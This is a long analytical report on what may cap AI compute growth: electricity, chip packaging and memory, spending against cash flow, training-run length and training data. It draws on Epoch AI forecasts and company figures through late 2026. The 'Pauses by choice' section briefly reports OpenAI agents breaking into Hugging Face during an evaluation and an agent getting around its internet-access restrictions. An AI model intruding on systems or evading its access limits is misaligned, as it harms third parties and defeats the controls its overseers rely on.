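The grid could also take on more data centres without new lines if they used less power at times of peak demand. According to Ostrovsky, partial shutdowns at those times that cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year, would free 76 GW of capacity. He acknowledges significant technical problems, which presumably explain why operators don't already do this.

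Electricity seems to limit how fast a particular developer can expand in a particular place more than it limits the industry's total growth. Chip sales have continued to grow quickly, and buyers would have little reason to keep ordering chips they could not power if electricity were the industry's tightest constraint.

### Packaging and memory

Chip production also takes time to expand, however much money is spent, and far fewer companies make chips than sell electricity. To build a chip like the H100, the manufacturer TSMC prints the processor on a silicon wafer and then joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data quickly enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. In 2024 the bottlenecks were the memory and the joining step, called advanced packaging. Wafer supply was not a bottleneck, since two million H100s, the top of the range projected for that year, would have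 used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production process.

TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to as many as 35,000 by the end of 2024, and to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would produce until 2026. They were on course to double or triple production in 2024, largely by converting capacity that had made ordinary memory. SK Hynix, the largest supplier, projected that demand would grow 60% a year in the longer term. From figures like these, Epoch AI projected that production of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

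The median projection, 100 million H100 equivalents available for training by 2030, would support a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP after allowing for competition between developers. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as several. If TSMC devoted all its most advanced capacity to AI chips, the projected run would be between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, roughly ten times larger. Even that range assumes TSMC's existing rate of expansion, so it is still some way from a limit set by physics or a finite stock of materials.

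Chip supply is still constrained in the short run. A packaging plant needs complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff, so a higher price this year mostly affects who gets the chips. Over several years, higher prices also pay for new plants and give manufacturers a reason to switch production away from other goods. Apple took around 90% of the capacity of TSMC's newest process in 2023, and Nvidia could outbid it for that kind of capacity because AI chips have high margins.

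Early forecasts of chip output were also too low. Epoch AI cited projections of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for 2024. The quarterly sales in a later Epoch AI dataset add up to about 2.7 million chips, counting both H100s and the upgraded H200s.

### Supply and demand in late 2026

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6x in 2023. These sales add to the world's stock of chips, so if they keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at about that rate too. An earlier estimate put the stock's growth since 2022 at 3.3x a year, which is higher because that period includes the 2023 surge.

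The largest individual sites have grown somewhat faster. In Epoch AI's record of leading data centres, the computing power of the largest site rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time at seven months for the largest site's computing power and ten months for its power capacity. Those rates are 3.3x and 2.3x a year, which implies that computing power per watt improved by about 43% a year. The forecast with EPRI puts that annual improvement at 40% for leading AI chips.

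The largest site in late 2026 is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and a September ranking by Epoch AI put its capacity at about 946 MW. If the record capacity keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 GW around September 2028. In the 2024 report, 5 GW was the top of the likely range for a single campus by 2030.

Demand for AI computing appears to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate is based on the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data out of memory, adjusted to match real tests. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as requests from long-running coding agents can. Capacity was growing about 3.4x a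 year.

Demand at current prices is estimated at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about 10x a year. For short requests, supply was at least five times demand, but that margin would disappear in about a year and a half at those growth rates. For the longest requests, demand may already have exceeded supply. Anthropic had cut its users' quotas at peak hours, which is what one would expect in a shortage.

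The size of the gap is very uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models, and better software keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given quality of answer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* later reports that capacity for serving AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while the underlying computing power grew 2.6x, because newer chips also improved in memory and communication. That would narrow the gap but not close it if demand is growing 10x. Since the estimates are for demand at current prices, higher prices could also close the gap without more chips.

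### Ceiling, surge or lull

The fall from 6x growth to 2.5x could mean that suppliers had reached a ceiling, that sales had returned to normal after an unusual year, or that buyers were between generations of chips. Epoch AI attributes the growth of 2023 to a surge, led by Nvidia's new H100, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

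The recent slowdown looks like a return to normal growth. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, close to the recent rate of 2.5x. The 6x growth in 2023 was the exception, and a forecaster who used that year as the baseline would mistake the end of a boom for a ceiling.

Growth in chip sales has also slowed before and then picked up. In Epoch AI's dataset, Nvidia's quarterly sales rose only from about 71,000 H100 equivalents in the second quarter of 2022 to 92,000 in the first quarter of 2023, while the company was replacing the A100 with the H100. They reached 212,000 in the next quarter. The new chip doesn't fully explain the jump, because ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, but a few slow quarters before a new generation don't necessarily mean that growth is over.

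Demand has exceeded supply, which is evidence of a ceiling. If growth had slowed because customers had lost interest, developers would have spare capacity and falling prices instead of quotas. So manufacturers' ability to expand probably limits how quickly sales can grow. New factories can raise this economic ceiling.

Sales in the third quarter of 2026 are also evidence against a fixed limit on output. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose about 65% in one quarter to roughly 800,000, and their combined computing power doubled. However, Broadcom might have obtained packaging and memory that would otherwise have gone to other companies, so total sales are a better test. If they rose sharply once Rubin shipped in volume, that would suggest the slowdown was a temporary lull. If growth stayed near 2.5x, that would suggest it had returned to normal. If growth fell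 well below 2.5x while prices rose, the case for a supply ceiling would be much stronger.

Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year, so even steady growth of 2.5x a year in chip supply would eventually constrain it. *AI in 2030* explains that the two rates could coexist because a frontier training run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was under way, which left room for runs to take a larger share. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, the stock of chips grows 2.5x and runs stay the same length, that share reaches 20% in about three and a half years and 100% in a little over six. A developer would run short well before 100%, since it has rivals and also needs chips to serve its customers. Growth of 4x to 5x a year is therefore a conditional regularity that cannot last far into the 2030s unless chip production speeds up.

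## Spending on training compute

Forecasters have argued since 2018 that cost would soon end the rapid growth in AI training compute, and enough time has passed to check some of the dates they predicted. If compute grows faster than the price of each operation falls, the cost of a run rises exponentially until no company or government will pay it. The date of this economic ceiling depends on the two rates and on how much the richest buyer will spend.

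### The 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known AI systems. Between AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than 11x a year.

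Better chips explained part of this growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most systems in the sample trained on one to eight graphics processors. From 2014 to 2016, large systems used 10 to 100. Larger batches and faster connections between processors then allowed researchers to use even more.

OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually. But the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, and the world was spending $1 trillion a year on hardware, so the researchers thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told a congressional committee that he expected it to last another five years.

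### The budget argument

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, calculated when the money would run out. Suppose the largest experiment costs C today and nobody will pay more than M. If compute takes *a* years to grow tenfold and the price of an operation takes *b* years to fall tenfold, cost reaches the limit after

t = log₁₀(M/C) ÷ (1/a − 1/b) years

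Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He set the spending limit at 1% of American GDP, or $200 billion, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Cost could therefore grow 20,000-fold, or 4.3 factors of ten, before reaching the limit. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years. The price of compute had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but only every 12 years more recently. The formula gives 5.5 years with the faster fall in prices and 4.5 with the slower one, so the trend had to end by about the start of 2024. Carey gives five to six years because he entered the number of years per tenfold change where the formula needs the number of tenfold changes per year, but this error moves his dates by less than six months. A private company with a limit of $20 billion, about the research budget of Amazon or Google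 at the time, would become unable to afford the trend during 2022.

The conclusion looked robust because the trend was so steep that raising Carey's limit tenfold would have let it continue for only about one more year.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, made a similar projection for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They assumed that training compute for record models would keep doubling every 3.4 months and priced it at Google's cloud rates. A record model would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2024 the cost would have passed $450 billion, which is what the Apollo programme's annual share of GDP would amount to in today's economy, and in June 2026 it would have passed the whole of American GDP. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP in May 2027. Lohn and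 Musser also estimated that by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI processor in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not broken already.

### How the trend broke

The trend had broken years before. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, used about 3.1 × 10²³. Compute had doubled once in a period when the old rate would have given nine doublings. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* made the same comparison over a slightly longer period and reported less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten between 2015 and 2018.

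A shortage of money did not cause this slowdown. Lohn and Musser's estimates of GPT-3's training cost range from $1.65 million to $4.6 million, thousands of times less than the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could afford. Carey's forecast was still correct, because he had presented his dates as upper bounds and allowed that growth might stop sooner, but the ceiling he calculated played no part in the slowdown. Brockman's five-year forecast was wrong.

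The most likely explanation is that the 2018 rate was a conditional regularity that could hold only while researchers were using few chips, which was bound to end early. They could multiply the number of chips so quickly because they had started with two. Once they were using hundreds or thousands, each further tenfold increase required new engineering and approval for the purchase. Lohn and Musser mention another possibility, that OpenAI had turned from training ever larger models to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, its programming tool.

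Their forecast came closest of these. They noticed that GPT-3 lay below the line and said that the slowdown might have begun. They were less accurate about what came next, because they expected developers to turn away from scale. Their example was a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters, which would take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million to train. Meta used that much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

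### Four to five times a year

Growth since then has been slower than in the 2018 trend, at about 4x to 5x a year for frontier models. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. The table compares AlexNet with Llama 3.1 405B to show how much each factor contributed over twelve years. Both runs are assumed to have achieved a third of their chips' peak speed, as is usual in OpenAI's analysis, and the length of Llama's run is inferred from that.

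| | AlexNet (2012) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Increase | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 16,000 | 8,000x | 2.1x |
| Peak speed of each chip (FLOP per second) | 1.6 × 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 630x | 1.7x |
| Length of run | 5.5 days | about 88 days | 16x | 1.3x |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 80 million x | 4.6x |

Using more chips contributed most to the growth in training compute, and it is also the most expensive factor to continue. Part of the gain in speed came from using less precise numbers, and developers cannot keep reducing precision indefinitely. Longer training runs contributed least, and their length is also limited.

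The close match between 4.6x a year and the usual figure is suspicious because the twelve years include both the fast growth before 2018 and the lull after it. Starting from AlphaGo Zero gives only 2.3x a year. A steady rate over the whole period therefore depends partly on which models someone chooses as endpoints.

Individual models also depart from the trend. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, though OpenAI has published neither figure. The company seems to have found more value in giving a smaller model more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's yearly spending on compute still rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, even though a chart of training compute for its main models would suggest that growth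 had stopped.

Slower growth in compute also postpones the budget limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of training runs grew about 3.1x a year from 2009 to 2022. At that rate, the cost would have taken nearly nine years to grow from the $10 million of Carey's experiment to $200 billion, which puts the limit in 2027.

### Lead times

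In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow before funding ran out. Nobody knows what a model trained with 1,000 times more compute would earn, so investors prefer to expand in stages and check the returns from each stage before starting the next. Larger stages take longer because they require things that nobody has built yet.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
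|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The researchers concluded from these estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and they assumed this stock was growing 2.2x a year. On that trend it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

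Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 factors of ten, which adds only 1.8 years to the lead time. The delay grows to five years if investors wait for each round to finish before they pay for the next. At 2.2x a year, the growth takes about 5.3 yearly rounds. The extra wait per round rises from zero to 1.8 years and averages 0.9, so the waits add up to nearly five years. If investors instead order the next round while builders are still working on the last one, only the final 1.8 years count, and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives in about 2032. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on whether investors wait between rounds as on how long a factory takes to build.

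Epoch AI acknowledges that investors might learn to judge returns from benchmarks without waiting for a finished product, and that the added lead time might be only four months per tenfold increase. The argument also applies to a developer's total stock of compute. Training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if they took a larger share of that stock.

### Spending in 2026

A year later, developers' spending had not slowed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company's own accounts show similar growth. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that its compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were up 329% from a year earlier, to 4.3 times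 as much.

Both growth rates are above the 2.2x that the lead-time forecast started from. It is too early to reject that forecast, because it predicts that most of the slowdown will come later, when developers need new chip factories. OpenAI's plans may already show some slowing. Its capacity grew about 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's plans imply growth of about 2.5x a year to 2027.

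Lead times affect the companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded what it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

But investors have not waited for returns as the forecast assumes. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, much of which investors arranged before revenue surged in 2026. By the end of September Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all on computing. Commitments this large mean that rounds of investment overlap, which favours the shorter delay.

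Total spending on compute is an imperfect guide to training compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. At least two-thirds went to training, research and internal use, but the company doesn't publish how this was split between final training runs and experiments.

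### When spending passed cash flow

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build most of the data centres. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared their capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Since 2023 capital spending had grown about 70% a year and cash flow 23%. At those rates, spending would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding.

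Big Tech's capital spending overtook its operating cash flow on schedule in the third quarter. Binance Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, put capital spending at $230 billion and operating cash flow at $199 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). Cash flow after capital spending had already fallen from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026).

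The projected dates for individual companies were less accurate. Epoch AI's trends implied that Alphabet's capital spending would exceed its operating cash flow in early 2027, but *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow* (UA.News, 2026) shows that this had happened by September 2026.

Spending more than doubled in a year as it approached the companies' cash flow, outpacing the 70% trend. It should have slowed if cash flow had been a ceiling. The companies borrowed to keep spending, and AI-related dollar bond issues reached about $419 billion by mid-October, around 90% more than in all of 2025. A forecaster could therefore use the two trend lines to predict accurately when spending would overtake cash flow, but be wrong to expect this to stop spending from growing.

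Borrowing also has a limit, which lenders set through the interest rate. On a $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's chips, most lenders accepted 5.75% or less because the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover part of their losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders without that protection, who would also be repaid last, wanted 8.5%. If lenders were close to the most they would risk on AI companies, we would expect the unprotected rate to rise and loans of this kind to fail. Shareholders were already less comfortable than lenders. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its third-quarter results, and Meta's fell 7%.

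### Revenue and the moving limit

Revenue has raised the budget limit more than anyone assumed in 2018. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic counts sales through cloud platforms more generously than OpenAI does, which inflates the total somewhat. Carey's limit for a private company was $20 billion, but Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. His limit for a government was 1% of GDP. According to Epoch AI, American investment in data centres and computing equipment reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, although that figure covers the whole sector, not a single training run.

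Applying Carey's formula from the present gives a new date. A run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size the trend implies for late 2026, would cost about $1 billion at 2024 rental prices. If compute grows 4x to 5x a year and computing per dollar doubles every two years, the cost of the largest run grows 2.8x to 3.5x a year and reaches $200 billion during 2031. The projected limit is about eight years later than it was in 2018, mostly because compute grew more slowly than in the trend Carey was testing. A tenfold increase in what buyers can pay would now delay it by about two years.

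Revenue growth cannot keep raising the limit at the recent pace for long. Revenue growing 3x a year would reach the size of the world economy in about six years, as You and Bye point out. This is not their forecast, but it means growth must slow by the early 2030s unless AI transforms the whole economy.

There may already be signs that revenue growth is slowing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Revenue grew about 2.5x in the second quarter and 1.45x in the third. The lower rate still amounts to 4.4x a year, enough to keep up with the company's spending on compute. Anthropic was also short of capacity, so the slowdown could reflect either weaker demand or too few chips to meet it.

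Commitments to buy computing capacity become dangerous if demand is weakening. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, while the company's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. A company that overestimates demand could be forced to cut spending abruptly, so the ceiling might appear in the data as a sudden drop rather than a gradual flattening.

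### Pauses by choice

In August and September 2026 developers also stopped some training for reasons unrelated to cost. OpenAI had the chips and money to continue, but its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. As OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), it then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing training of its most capable models.

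On a chart of training compute, pauses like these can look like a ceiling. If compute grows 4.5x a year, a two-week pause leaves the largest run about 6% below trend, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of its size. A six-month pause would leave it at less than half the trend level and reduce that year's growth to 2.1x, and a shortage of money or chips could produce the same slowdown.

The date when growth resumes and the level it returns to would help distinguish a developer that paused by choice from one that ran out of money. A developer that pauses by choice keeps receiving the chips it has ordered, so when it resumes it can train a model close to the size the old trend implied. A developer that has run out of money has cancelled those orders and stays below the trend. Spending figures should show the difference sooner. Anthropic's spending on compute rose to a record in the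 quarter when it paused. This test would become less reliable if pauses lasted long enough to delay new products, because the lost revenue would reduce what developers could spend.

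## How long a training run can usefully last

A developer can get more compute from the same chips by running them for longer, but chips and algorithms keep improving during the run. A developer who starts a five-year run today could lose to a rival who waits three years and then trains for two. Beyond some length, extending a run is a worse use of money than starting later, so there is an economic ceiling on how long runs can usefully last.

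Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues made a half-serious version of this argument in their 1999 paper *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months and asked when to buy a computer for a long calculation. If the calculation would take 41.2 months on current machines, the best plan was to wait a year, buy a faster computer and finish 26 months later, about three months sooner than by starting at once. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on current machines was best started immediately.

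### Deriving the best length

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the idea to AI. In their simplest case, a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and must finish training by a deadline T. If it buys the chips and starts at time S, it gets compute in proportion to

exp(gS) × (T − S)

where g is the yearly rate of improvement, written as a natural logarithm. Chips that offer 1.32 times as much computing per dollar each year have g = ln 1.32, or about 0.28. Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. The derivative with respect to S is exp(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

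T − S = 1/g

The best run therefore lasts 1/g years, whatever the deadline. If g is 0.82, for example, delaying the start by a month makes the remaining training about 7% more productive. With 24 months left, the delay takes away only 4% of the training time, so the developer gains by waiting. With six months left, it takes away 17%, and the developer should already have started. The gain and the loss are equal when just under 15 months remain.

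Real developers rarely have a fixed deadline. Gottbrath and colleagues instead fixed the amount of computing and looked for the earliest finishing date. The best run still lasts 1/g, which is 26 months when the doubling time is 18 months.

The penalty for missing the best length is small, so a developer that exceeds it by a few months loses very little compute. A run of length L gets gL × exp(1 − gL) of the maximum compute, so a run half as long as the best gets 82% and a run twice as long gets 74%.

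### From 43 months to nine

Sevilla and colleagues first calculated the limit from hardware progress alone. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because they let a developer achieve more with each operation, so their rate of improvement adds to g. The researchers took this rate from a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7x a year. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with algorithmic progress of 3x a year.

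| Estimate | Hardware progress | Algorithmic progress | g | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, hardware only | 1.32x a year | not counted | 0.28 | 43 months |
| 2022, with algorithms | 1.32x a year | 1.7x a year | 0.82 | 15 months |
| 2025, with algorithms | 1.35x a year | 3x a year | 1.40 | 9 months |

The limit fell by six months between 2022 and 2025 because of a new estimate of algorithmic progress. The revised figure for hardware changed it by less than a week. Researchers still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's range of 2x to 6x a year is the main reason its limit could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If progress sped up to 9x a year, the limit would fall below five months.

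### A test against past runs

In 2023, a student mentored by Epoch AI researchers tested the model against records of past training runs and concluded that developers do not choose run lengths this way.

Two of the assumptions looked false from the start. New generations of chips arrive only every one or two years, rather than improving smoothly, so a developer that postponed a two-month run by a month would usually train on the same chips. The model also counts the whole price of the chips as a cost of one run, although the developer can use them for other work afterwards. If developers could rent any number of chips for any period, their best plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and then rent an enormous number. Limits on moving data between chips rule out this extreme, but being able to reuse or rent chips still favours runs shorter than 1/g.

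The student combined several of Epoch AI's datasets into a list of 746 runs, of which only 95 had enough information for most of the analysis. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That exceeded the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months, which accounted for growing budgets as well as better chips and algorithms. No run exceeded the other versions, which ranged from 9 to 43 months.

The data gave less support to the model as a description of how developers decide. On average, developers trained on a type of chip released two and a half years earlier, which provided about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. If they were trading run length against chip quality, the longer runs in any year should have used less cost-effective chips. The student found this pattern only in 2016, a year with four runs. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open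 models, said they did not plan around hardware improvements because the jumps were too hard to predict.

Compute per dollar also rose steeply with run length, even among runs of more than 100 hours, so developers could apparently have got more for their money by training for longer. This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the model itself predicts the correlation for runs much shorter than 1/g. The student did not find the correlation surprising either, because compute is proportional to run length and the lengths varied by several orders of magnitude.

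The student was more than 95% confident that the model misdescribed past decisions but still found its upper limits plausible. Such a limit can hold even if developers never calculate 1/g, as long as much longer runs would be outcompeted. But many other models would also predict that nobody trains for longer than nine months, so the absence of such runs is weak evidence for this one. Extrapolating the longest run of each year, without any theory to explain the trend, gave a maximum of 6.6 months in 2030.

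The objections about hardware also affect the 2025 version less, because algorithms now account for almost four-fifths of g. Even if waiting brought no better chips, the limit would rise only from 8.6 to 10.9 months.

### Changing chips and algorithms during a run

A developer can save a partly trained model, move it to new hardware and continue the run there. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), researchers who were short of time moved two small models to faster chips partway through runs of about two weeks.

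Upgrades like this matter most when budgets are growing. A growing budget gives a developer another reason to wait if it has to buy all its chips at the start. It has less reason to wait if it can add chips as the money comes in, so Epoch AI left budget growth out of its 2025 estimate. But in May 2026 Epoch AI added a case to Sevilla and colleagues' report in which growing budgets still shorten the optimal run length, because the developer can add chips but has to keep its original algorithm. Much of the compute arrives late in the run, so starting later loses only the smaller early part and lets the developer use a better algorithm for the rest.

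The table shows how the limit depends on what a developer can change. Sevilla and colleagues give the first three figures in the 2022 column. The others come from applying the same reasoning to the 2025 rates, and to a developer that can always switch to the latest algorithm without penalty. Every case with a growing budget assumes that it grows 2.8x a year.

| What the developer can change during the run | Best length at 2022 rates | Best length at 2025 rates |
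|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with a fixed budget | 15 months | 9 months |
| Nothing, with a growing budget | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| Chips, with a growing budget | 10 months | 7 months |
| Chips and algorithms, with a growing budget | 24 months | 17 months |

If developers can add chips but not change algorithms, the limit at 2025 rates is about seven months, not nine. If they can do both, it rises from nine months to 17. A limit remains because developers cannot spend the same money on chips today and on better chips next year.

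OpenAI changed the algorithm during a training run of OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2. The run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In that time the team changed the training process, the network or the version of the game more than twenty times. Each time, they used a method they called surgery to convert the old network into one that fitted the new set-up and played about as well. The system went on to beat the world champions.

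The team then trained a second system from scratch with the final settings. Training took two months and about a fifth of the original's compute, and the new system won more than 98% of its games against the original. This fits the model's prediction that a run started later with better methods can overtake a longer one. Surgery had preserved the original system's skill at each change, but that system levelled off below the standard the new one reached.

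However, the second run was possible only because of what the team had learned during the first. Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining after each major change would have stretched a ten-month project to 40 months, though in practice they would have made fewer changes. They recommend surgery when methods are still changing, but see little need for it when developers know the final set-up in advance.

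Continued training therefore weakens the limit without removing it. A company that keeps improving one model can release versions before the run ends. But if the model's basic design becomes outdated and is hard to change, the company risks falling behind a rival that starts afresh.

OpenAI Five also shows that run length can be ambiguous. The run took 296 calendar days, but only 180 of them counted as training, because the team sometimes restarted or went back to an earlier version. The longest run in the student's data also lasted 180 days and dated from 2019, so it was almost certainly this one. Measured in calendar days, it exceeded the nine-month limit.

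### Are runs still getting longer?

According to Epoch AI, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. The estimate uses 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. If the trend continued, training time would reach the nine-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Reaching the limit could slow the growth of training compute. In Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018, training time grew 1.53x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs contributed about a third of the growth. Without them, compute would have grown about 2.7x a year instead of 4.2x, unless developers had increased the number of chips 2.6x a year to compensate.

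But the largest individual runs stopped getting longer well before the projected date. According to Epoch AI, GPT-3 (2020) trained for 15 days, Google's PaLM (2022) for 64 days and GPT-4 (2023) for 95 days. After that, Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days, Llama 3.1 405B took 89 and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 90. If training times had followed the 1.4x trend after GPT-4, a model released alongside Grok 3 would have taken about six months to train. The trend fitted since 2020 seems to combine a steep rise up to 2023 with a plateau afterwards.

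The few public figures for 2026 don't suggest that runs have become longer. According to the blogger alby13 (2026), Elon Musk said in April that pre-training a model with 10 trillion parameters would take about two months. This figure is second-hand and excludes the later stages of training. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a fuller record for a much smaller model, which took 23 days to pre-train and about 41 days including the later stages. That model used less than a thousandth of Grok 3's compute, so its schedule is a poor guide to frontier runs.

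If frontier runs have levelled off at about three months, the nine-month limit is not the reason. In the fixed-budget version of the model, a three-month run gets about two-thirds of the compute that the same money could buy with the best timing. Developers may accept less compute because they would lose attention and customers by releasing late. Long runs are also hard to keep going. Sevilla and colleagues note that failures kept Meta from training its OPT model for more than a day or two at a time on one large cluster.

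Training compute kept growing even without longer runs. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in a slightly shorter training run, which amounts to growth of 4.3x a year. This compares only two models from different companies, but it shows that developers could replace longer runs with another source of growth.

Developers who use short runs can also lengthen them if chips become scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. Doing the same computation over twice the time would take half as many. Extending a three-month run to the nine-month limit would triple its compute on the same chips.

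## The supply of training data and the growth of reinforcement learning

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people have written, and developers add computing power much faster than people write. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3% a year and the growth of compute used for this kind of training at 4x a year. The stock of human writing is finite, so it sets a physical ceiling.

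A correct forecast that training text will run out does not show that AI capability will level off. Developers might use all the text and still improve models by training on it several times or building larger models. Capability would level off only if training on text stopped producing improvements and no other method replaced it.

### Two estimates of the stock

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated when training would use up the available text. Developers preferred text that had passed a quality check, such as books, scientific papers, news and web pages recommended by readers. The researchers added up the words in digitised books, papers and public code, assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, and estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text. The largest training set already had 2 trillion, and datasets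 were doubling every 16 months. Lower-quality text, including social media posts and recorded speech, would last until the 2030s or 2040s.

In 2024, Epoch AI revised its estimate of the supply of training text, starting from the roughly 510 trillion tokens that search engines index. It assumed that 10% to 40% of this text would survive filtering, and that training on the remainder repeatedly would make it worth three to five times as many tokens. Multiplying the low figures gives about 150 trillion tokens, and multiplying the high figures gives about 1 quadrillion. Epoch AI's summary, *Will we run out of data?*, gives a central estimate of 300 trillion.

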